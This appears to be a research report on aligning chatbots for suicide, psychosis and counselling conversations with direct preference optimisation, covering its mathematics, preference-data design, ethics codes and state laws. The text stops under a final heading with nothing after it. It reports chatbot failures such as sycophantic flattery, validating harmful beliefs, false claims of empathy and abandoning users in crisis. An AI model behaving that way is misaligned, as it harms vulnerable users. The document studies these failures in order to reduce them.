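# Direct Preference Optimisation for Ethical Dialogue Models in Mental Health and Other Sensitive Domains

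## What it takes to align a chatbot for sensitive conversations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of adjusting a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, once it can write fluent text. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same conversation, mark the better reply in each pair, and train the model to favour the better ones. DPO is one of several methods for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Researchers have applied DPO to chatbots that talk with people about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other subjects where mistakes can cause serious harm and good behaviour is hard to define.

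Suppose a woman tells an assistant late at night that she is worn out and that her family would be fine without her. A few messages later, she asks for help writing a notice to find her cat a new home. The assistant could write a charming notice and add tips on vetting adopters. Or it could connect the request with her earlier remarks, ask her plainly whether she is thinking about killing herself, give her the number of a crisis line, and offer to return to the notice afterwards.

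The direct question is the better reply because of what she wrote earlier. Without that context, the request would be harmless and the notice would answer it well. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the general problem that an ordinary request can mean something very different after signs of distress, some of which may have appeared in an earlier conversation.

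A preference pair consists of the conversation so far and two replies, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). It records only a comparison. Between the cheerful notice and a curt refusal with a hotline number attached, a rater might well choose the refusal, though few counsellors would be happy with it. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) objects to asking for the "less harmful" of two replies because the chosen one may still do harm.

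### What makes a domain sensitive

A domain is sensitive when its users are often vulnerable, a bad reply can do severe harm, a human helper in the same position would have professional duties, and users disclose things they tell almost nobody else. Each of these conditions makes preference training harder.

Vulnerable users are not always able to judge the quality of the help they get. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers cautioned that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. This tendency is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A user's thumbs-up is among the least trustworthy preference data in these conversations, though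 it is about the cheapest a developer can get.

The harm at stake includes death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) noted that a court had combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. These lawsuits are allegations and do not establish what a chatbot's reply caused, but they explain why developers treat one very bad reply as more serious than its small effect on an average score.

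A counsellor has to keep confidences, work within the limits of their training, and act when a client's life is in danger. A chatbot has no professional licence and usually can't act outside the conversation. Developers have to decide which of a counsellor's duties the model should imitate, which it should hand over to a person, and which the surrounding product should handle. OpenAI, for example, planned a feature that would notify a contact chosen by an adult user when that user may need support.

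In the RAND survey, 63% of the young chatbot users had told nobody that they used one for this purpose. Because people keep these conversations private, the ones most useful for training a model are the hardest for researchers to collect or show to raters.

Research on training chatbots for sensitive conversations covers counselling, crisis support, addiction, autism intervention and medical consultation. Most of the evidence concerns mental health, and most of the experiments use small open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and retrain. The results may not apply to the much larger commercial systems that most people talk to.

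### How many people have these conversations

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of acute trouble. OpenAI has not published newer estimates, but its user base has grown to more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The right-hand column below applies the 2025 rates to that total.

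| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People a week, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be summed because one person can show more than one sign. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI warned, because detection errors have a large effect when the signs are rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of users with suicidal planning and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 in a million users would show the signs. The detector would flag 1,350 of them, along with about 1,000 people who showed no such signs. If the false alarm rate rose to two in a thousand, the total number of flags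 would rise by more than 40%, even if the users had not changed.

Surveys use a much broader measure, which is whether people ever turn to a chatbot for support. In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, RAND found that 19.2% had done so when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That share represents about 8.2 million people and is close to the 19.8% who reported counselling from a mental health professional.

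Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults get emotional support from chatbots. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks down the same survey by age, shows that this share falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over. Medical advice is a more common use at every age, reported by 27% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest.

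The shares are higher among people who already use the technology. Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular UK users turned to language models for personal and emotional support. Gawel (2026) reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that a similar share of adult generative AI users sought help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The last figure matters most for training because it suggests that the people a bad reply could hurt most are overrepresented among those seeking this help.

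### From raw text to preferences

A chatbot's training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of books, articles and websites. The model learns grammar, a great deal of general knowledge and how different kinds of text tend to continue. Pretraining does not specifically teach it to answer a distressed person well. Many of the replies to despair on the internet are cruel or useless, and the model learns to produce those too.

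The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies. For the woman with the cat, somebody writes a good response, and training makes those words more probable after that conversation. Clinicians who advised OpenAI wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, which is the sort of material SFT needs. But SFT uses only good replies, so no example marks the cheerful notice as a mistake.

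Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to favour the replies people prefer. First, people compare or rank several replies that a model has written. Developers then use the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes in a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a numerical score. The reward model is trained to score preferred replies above the others. Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the chatbot the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability.

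The reward model can only learn what the raters' choices contain. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an influential early experiment whose researchers left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". In another experiment they cite, raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. That preference may be tolerable when training a chatbot to suggest recipes, but when a user hints at suicide, a rater who judges by polish could easily prefer a well-written answer that misses the hint.

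Some developers replace the human raters with a model judge, a language model prompted to compare replies. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report an estimate that this costs about a tenth as much. Any blind spot in the judge also passes into the training data.

DPO is used at the same stage as RLHF and with the same kind of data, but it drops the separate reward model and the scoring of fresh replies. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, while a frozen copy of the original model limits how far the policy drifts. This makes DPO much simpler to run, which largely explains its appeal to small research groups, though someone still has to produce the preference pairs.

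*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected replies adds. The team trained one model by SFT and another by DPO, both on preferences about empathy, and compared them with five other models on 600 therapeutic questions. The judge was a language model playing 50 patients, whose profiles came from a survey of people with experience of mental illness. Averaged over all its match-ups, the DPO model had a win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred its reply) of 93.6% on empathy, against 20.9% for the SFT model. On safety, their win rates were 47.8% and 44.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

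These percentages depend on which models were compared, and the ratings came from a model rather than patients. Still, training on pairs chosen for empathy greatly increased the model's rated empathy but barely distinguished it from the SFT model on safety. Existing preference datasets are even further from a clinician's concerns. Beikzadeh and colleagues note that the widely used ones mainly reflect topics such as programming and storytelling.

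### Training, prompting and filtering

Developers can also steer a chatbot without retraining it. A system prompt gives the model written instructions before the conversation starts. An external filter is a separate program that checks messages or replies and intervenes when it detects a problem. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses both alongside training. Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations, and its training uses reinforcement learning, guided partly by human preference data and partly by data the company generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. A small classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and triggers a banner pointing the user to a helpline or other human support.

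A system prompt is quick to write and correct. If a helpline changes its number, a developer can fix the prompt in a minute. But the prompt works only as well as the model follows it, and another company building on the same model may write a different prompt or none. Anthropic runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

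Because a filter is independent of the chatbot, it can catch a dangerous exchange that the chatbot handles badly. It then has only a few options, such as blocking a reply, showing a banner or, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations, passing the user to a safer model, and it cannot write a suitable reply to the woman with the cat.

Training changes what the model tends to write, including in situations that no prompt writer foresaw. With an open model, anyone who downloads the weights also gets the effects of training, but can run the model without the developer's prompt and filter. However, training needs a lot of good data, and a developer cannot check what the model has learned by reading its weights, as they could read a prompt. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions DPO in its account of this work, so most of what is known about DPO in these domains comes from academic experiments.

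### The order of the work

A DPO project of this kind starts by turning guidelines such as "take signs of suicide risk seriously" into tests that a rater can use to compare two replies. The team then needs conversations in which those tests matter, whether real, written by experts or generated by a model. Clinicians, people who have lived with the condition, or a model used in their place then judge the replies, and the team builds preference pairs from these judgements. Choosing the rejected reply deserves as much care as choosing the good one, because the model learns from the difference between them. Training comes last and is often the shortest step.

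Testing comes last on this list, but a sensible team plans it at the start. OpenAI defines the problem, measures it, gets a review from outside experts, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. Without the first measurement, a team can report how its new model behaves, but not whether the training improved it.

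## How direct preference optimisation changes a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to use algebra to remove the reward model from RLHF. Developers can compute the resulting formula, the DPO loss, directly from preference pairs. The assumptions behind the formula explain several of the method's weaknesses.

### A model of how people choose

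The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply y to a conversation x has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that people usually but not always pick the reply with the higher reward. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

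The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so the model can predict the same preference for a pair of dangerous replies as for a pair of excellent ones. This is the mathematical form of Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues' objection to asking for the "less harmful" reply. The model also puts all quality on a single scale. If half of a group of clinicians firmly prefer reply A and the other half firmly prefer reply B, it gives the two replies equal rewards, as it would if none of the clinicians had a preference.

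### How the reward model drops out

RLHF looks for the policy, written π, that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, the frozen copy from before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the replies that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy assigns more probability to replies that the reference model would rarely produce. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is only accurate for replies like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy may end up giving the same few high-scoring answers to everything.

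For any given reward, this problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy π\* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

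Nobody can use this solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁸¹ replies of 100 tokens. But the equation also works in the other direction, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The next step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both replies in a pair answer the same conversation, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference between them. The remaining terms are probabilities that a language model can calculate. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that for any reward function, some policy expresses the same preferences, so the substitution does not restrict the preferences a policy can represent.

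### The loss and its gradient

The last step replaces the ideal policy π\* with the policy in training, and adjusts that policy to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, the calculation is

margin = β × [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ]

loss = −log σ(margin)

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen reply has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The function σ converts the margin into the probability that a rater would make the recorded choice. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is close to zero when the probability is close to 1. Training minimises the average penalty over all the pairs.

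Each training step moves the model's weights downhill on the loss, which means against its gradient. For one pair, that direction is

β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely, and the factor σ(−margin) sets the size of this change. The factor is 0.5 at the start, falls towards zero as the policy learns the pair, and approaches 1 when the policy has moved the wrong way. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

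The weighting can amplify a rater's mistake. Suppose a policy has learned from hundreds of pairs to ask about suicide, and is then trained on one pair in which a rater mistakenly rejected the reply that asks. The formula treats the policy as wrong and gives that pair extra weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data.

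They also point out that standard DPO compares whole replies, so one error counts against the rest of the reply. If a rejected reply opens with a kind and sensible sentence and goes wrong in the next, training penalises both.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of the woman with the cat, the chosen reply asks her about suicide, and the rejected reply is the cheerful notice. The numbers below are invented, with β = 0.1. Each is the logarithm of the probability of a complete reply, which is tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of many tokens.

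| | Chosen: asks about suicide | Rejected: cheerful notice |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability in the reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability in the policy after training | −41 | −48 |
| Change | −1 | −10 |

At first the policy and the reference model are identical. Both are about seven times as likely to write the notice as the question. The margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

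After training, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 10) = 0.9. The implied probability of the rater's choice is 71%, and the loss has fallen to 0.341. The policy is about 1,100 times as likely to write the question as to write the notice.

The chosen reply has nevertheless fallen to 37% of its original probability. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it would also be 0.341 if the chosen reply had risen to −31 and the rejected one had stayed at −38. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability the two replies lost has gone to replies outside the pair. These might include a gentler wording of the same question, or a curt refusal. Researchers call this shift likelihood displacement, and it is one reason a falling loss does not show that a model has become safer.

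DPO's reliance on differences between replies can also be an advantage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team found that more SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made their own reasoning model worse. They then paired such answers with much poorer ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO on these pairs improved the model. This is encouraging for a small clinical team, since the chosen replies need not be perfect. But the policy learns whatever separates the two replies, which may be their fluency rather than their handling of risk.

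### What β does

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In the exact solution, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's probability, relative to the alternatives, by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 but only about 7 when β is 0.5. The reference model's original probabilities therefore have much more influence at the higher β.

The loss shows the same effect. To reach an implied preference of 90%, the two log-ratios have to differ by 22 when β is 0.1 but by only 4.4 when β is 0.5. With the larger β, the weight on the pair therefore shrinks after a much smaller change in the log-ratios.

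Beta does not set a hard limit, though. If a dataset always marks the same reply as better, widening the margin keeps lowering the loss slightly, so the learning rate and the number of steps matter too. The Olmo team found that stopping early was important for good results.

Published values of β vary widely. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used 5 when it repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage. These values are hard to compare across projects, partly because some teams add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, while others take an average, which makes the differences far smaller and calls for a larger β. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of the usual setting, so its larger values mean stronger pressure from the preferences.

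### One pass or repeated rounds

Standard DPO keeps two models in memory, while classic RLHF needs four, according to Xiao and colleagues. Early results suggested that using fewer models did not reduce performance. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters (weights) on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries had a win rate of about 61% against human-written ones, compared with 57% for RLHF.

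Xiao and colleagues conclude from later research that DPO copes poorly with prompts unlike its training data, and that RLHF does better because its separate reward model can learn more general preferences. In the original experiments, however, DPO kept its lead when the same models summarised news articles, with a win rate of 36% against RLHF's 26%. That was one change of material on one task, and the DPO team called for more study. A person in crisis may write things unlike anything in the training conversations, so the later and broader evidence deserves more weight here.

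Part of the problem is that the dataset is usually fixed. Developers collect pairs once, often from a public dataset of another model's replies, and train on them. As the policy changes, its replies become less like those in the data. If it starts telling every sad user to call an ambulance, the dataset may contain no pair that marks this as a mistake.

Iterative DPO collects new pairs as the policy changes. The team samples several replies to each prompt from the current policy, has people or a model score them, pairs high scorers with low scorers, and trains on the pairs. It then repeats the process with the newly trained policy. Because the replies are on-policy, each round can correct errors that the model currently makes. If the team also freezes each new policy as the next reference model, β limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves over several rounds.

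*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a single round of direct preference optimisation. The team sampled four replies per prompt from the SFT model. A model judge scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and scored replies to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The team paired the best reply with the worst, dropping helpfulness pairs if the best score was 6 or lower or the gap was less than 2 points. It also excluded pairs where one reply was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to write longer replies. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model, fewer than 1% of them from safety prompts.

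Each further round of training needs new preference judgements. Clinicians can't rate thousands of new replies every time the policy changes, so a model usually judges them instead. Any bias in that model's judgements then influences the policy again in each round, which raises the risk of over-optimisation, where the measured preference improves while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse.

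### Two variants: IPO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes it as seeking a policy that people prefer to a reference policy, with a penalty that limits the change. Its loss pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, so a pair on which every rater agrees does not keep pushing the policy further from the reference.

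Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model, so its loss no longer explicitly ties the model to its earlier behaviour. It scores each reply by its average log-probability per token, and training aims to make the chosen reply's score exceed the rejected reply's by a set margin. Xiao and colleagues list SimPO among the remedies for models that exploit shortcuts such as reply length.

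Other variants handle several criteria at once, which matters when warmth and safety conflict.

### Where DPO stands in 2025 and 2026

DPO remains in common use among developers of open models, usually after SFT and often before a final stage of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is the best place to see what each stage contributes, because Ettinger and colleagues published scores after all three. These are the results for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a version for general chat:

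| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat, scored by a model judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the large gain in chat, but some of it was lost in the next stage. Mathematics gained most from reinforcement learning. The safety score fell by about three points after DPO, although roughly a tenth of the prompts in the preference data came from safety datasets. The score did not fall in the smaller 7B version, so the drop may not be a general effect of DPO, but neither result suggests that a broad preference dataset improves safety by itself. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a clearer problem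 in a 7B Olmo 3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to writing, instruction following and safety in a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They compared the model mainly with systems from 2023 and 2024, so its training recipe may be older than the 2026 date suggests. They found that DPO helped most on tasks where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but cannot list every good answer. Counselling fits that description, but their safety pairs taught the model which requests to refuse, a narrower skill than answering someone in distress.

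*Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic and English models, combines DPO with a form of reinforcement learning to improve instruction following and safety. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that the team's first DPO run with Olmo's preference data converged normally, but the model scored lower on standard tests than it had after SFT. DPO appeared to conflict with the mechanisms that spread work across different parts of a mixture-of-experts network. When the team switched these off, DPO made the replies more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning.

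Some developers go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes this order, using the team's own reinforcement learning method. The approach suits mathematics and programming because software can check a new answer or run the code. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used such checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, but used a model to judge open-ended chat. For the 32B reasoning model, generating replies during reinforcement learning took about five times as much computing power as the training itself. No program can verify that a reply to a suicidal person was the right one, so in sensitive conversations reinforcement learning loses much of its advantage over DPO but still needs a lot of computing power.

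Much less is public about the leading commercial models. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO a standard method and notes that OpenAI lets customers apply it to GPT-4.1 models through its fine-tuning service. That does not reveal how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work on sensitive conversations do not mention DPO. They also omit the preference pairs and scores for each training stage that outsiders would need to work out what preference training contributed.

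## Turning ethical guidelines into criteria for comparing replies

"Avoid harm" is a sound guideline, but it is too general for a rater to choose between two replies using it alone. Someone first has to turn it into a criterion, a test that usually gives the same answer when different people apply it to the same text. Such guidelines come from professional codes, laws and chatbot developers, and they sometimes conflict.

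### Codes, laws and company rules

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) combines aspirational principles, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's rights and dignity, with enforceable standards. The standards require psychologists to work within their competence or refer the client to someone else, protect confidentiality, and avoid harming clients or discriminating unfairly. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the codes of different professional bodies as largely similar and cites training standards that require counsellors to know how to assess and respond to a risk of suicide.

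Laws add duties for companies. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as following. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) named the same seven in November. The laws differ a good deal, with Tennessee's barring AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals and Vermont's barring AI from delivering mental health services independently.

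In Illinois, a licensed professional may use AI for scheduling, record-keeping and similar support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* counts "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to a distressed person in a clinical or professional setting as therapeutic communication. Companies also may not offer therapy to the public without a licensed professional, and each violation can cost up to $10,000. A team could therefore train a model to write the warm replies its raters like and still be unable to sell it as a therapist in Illinois.

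California has concentrated on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators can hardly make these referrals without detecting such thoughts, yet Illinois forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect emotions or mental states. A 2026 California bill, SB 903, would have brought the state's law closer to Illinois's. According to Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026), the bill's author wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The governor vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

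California's governor signed SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. Operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The law also requires independent safety audits and lets harmed children sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). From January 2027, New York will prohibit a dozen types of "unsafe" companion feature for users under 18 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). An Oregon law that also takes effect that month requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt with a crisis referral (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

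Legal wording usually has to be rewritten before raters can use it as a criterion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June, when it barred "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. The bill defined these by their purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and by their likely effect on the user's autonomy. A rater cannot see either of these in a single reply, so the team needs a substitute that can be checked in the text, such as "the reply agrees with a claim that the conversation gives good reason to doubt".

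Developers' own rules come closer to describing how a model should reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct anyone with suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. At the time, OpenAI might refer an imminent threat to other people to the police, but it did not refer cases of self-harm, a privacy choice that readers could not detect from any reply.

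### Fifteen breaches

Iftikhar and colleagues spent 18 months studying what goes wrong when a chatbot acts as a counsellor. Seven peer counsellors from an online support platform prompted several language models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors then played the client in 110 sessions and met regularly to discuss the results.

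The researchers also took 27 public transcripts of sessions with human counsellors and used a model to write new replies to the clients' messages. Three licensed psychologists with CBT experience judged these simulated sessions. From both groups' comments, the researchers derived 15 kinds of ethical breach under five themes. They did not sort the breaches by where a rater could detect them, but their descriptions make this possible:

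| Theme | Breaches | Where a rater could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit to the client | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience | Rigidity shows over several replies; dismissal shows in one |
| Poor collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting", such as wrongly blaming clients for their distress | Mostly in one reply |
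| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or feel; posing as a companion | A claim shows in one reply; dependence builds up over time |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | Often only by comparing replies to different users |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Mishandling a crisis; not recognising its own limits; abandoning the client; serving less knowledgeable users worse | Mostly in one reply; unequal service shows only across users |

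The list identifies kinds of failure but does not measure how often each occurs. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, are now old, and the three psychologists worked in one country. The list is therefore more useful to a team writing criteria as a checklist than as a description of current chatbots. Iftikhar and colleagues studied models that had instructions but no extra training, and called for research on whether fine-tuned models commit subtler breaches.

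### What one reply can show

Preference pairs are well suited to identifying replies that validate an unhealthy belief, because a rater needs only the reply and the messages before it to judge them. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this a heavy burden to bear and did not question it, and the psychologists judged that the reply had reinforced the belief.

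Abandonment is nearly as easy to see. When another client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, the chatbot answered that it couldn't provide the help they needed and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One psychologist called this unethical because the client had just described being rejected, and thought the reply should have given a crisis number, shown compassion and explained the limits of the chatbot's training. A rater can check for these three things to tell whether a reply declines only to treat the client or also to talk to them.

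Raters can miss other breaches when they see only one reply at a time. The chatbots kept labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT category, but any one of those replies might have looked competent. OpenAI has found that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A team can include long conversations in its preference pairs, but each pair still compares only possible next replies.

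Bias can be even harder to detect. One peer counsellor found that the system often flagged messages about female perpetrators of abuse, but not a similar message about a man. Someone who saw only the first session might have blamed an overcautious filter. To find the bias, a team has to change one detail about the user and compare the model's replies.

Some duties cannot be met by the wording of a reply. A reply can avoid promising secrecy, but the company decides who reads the conversation and how long to keep it. The June version of SB 1119 would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default, unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would protect privacy, but it would also stop a chatbot from connecting an odd request with despair the child expressed a week earlier. Only the company can make sure that a human counsellor is available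 when the model suggests one.

### Choosing the form of the criteria

Once a team knows which duties can be judged from a reply, it has to decide whether to treat each one as a hard constraint or a graded quality. Breaking a hard constraint disqualifies a reply, however good it is otherwise, while a graded quality, such as warmth, only raises or lowers the score.

In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had two raters with psychiatric training score replies from nine older models. They rated guidance, informativeness, safety, empathy, helpfulness and interpretation from 1 to 5. If these scores are averaged, a reply with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else gets 4.3, which beats a reply with 4 for everything. The researchers partly guarded against this by also counting low scores and recording each model's lowest score.

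Their results point to another problem with averages. Safety scores averaged 4.89 and varied little, while empathy scores averaged 4.03 and varied about twice as much. When nearly every reply scores near the maximum for safety, safety seldom decides which of two replies has the higher average, so a model trained on those averages would mostly learn about the other qualities.

Hard constraints have their own drawbacks. If a rater wrongly decides that a good reply breaks one, training pushes the model away from that reply. Bad replies can also satisfy a crude constraint. If the only rule for a crisis is "give a helpline number", a curt refusal that includes a number will pass. It makes sense to have only a few constraints, and to write them so that raters can check them against the text of a reply.

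DPO has no separate mechanism for hard constraints, so the team has to apply them when it builds the preference pairs. A reply that breaks a constraint should always rank below one that does not, and the team should exclude pairs in which both replies break a constraint. Even then, training only makes replies that break constraints less likely relative to the chosen replies.

The team also has to choose between asking raters for one overall preference and asking for separate scores. An overall preference is quick to give and can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, but it does not record the reason for the choice. Separate scores show whether a reply lost on safety or on style, and the team can change their weights later without asking clinicians to rate the replies again. PsyCoPref, a dataset of counselling preferences, uses seven separate principles. Separate scores take more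 work, however. In Badawi and colleagues' study, six scores from each of two raters for 4,500 replies came to 54,000 judgements. DPO also needs a single winner for each pair, so somebody still has to decide how much each score counts.

Which reply is preferred can depend on who sets the criteria. The practitioners who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues called it unethical to design chatbots to show human-like empathy, and objected to phrases such as "I understand" because a model has no experience to draw on. But Badawi and colleagues gave higher marks for empathy, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to use empathic language. A workable compromise is to allow statements about the user ("that sounds exhausting") and mark down claims about the model's own feelings ("I know how you feel").

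Clinicians are better placed than patients to recognise a reply that feels comforting but strengthens a harmful belief. They can draw on established scales for judging human therapists, such as those for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Patients know more about which replies feel patronising or miss the point. Beikzadeh and colleagues, for example, based their criteria on a survey of 335 people. Clinicians should probably make the final decision on hard constraints, where a mistake can be fatal, but there is much less reason for them alone to decide how much advice or warmth people want.

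### One rule, worked through

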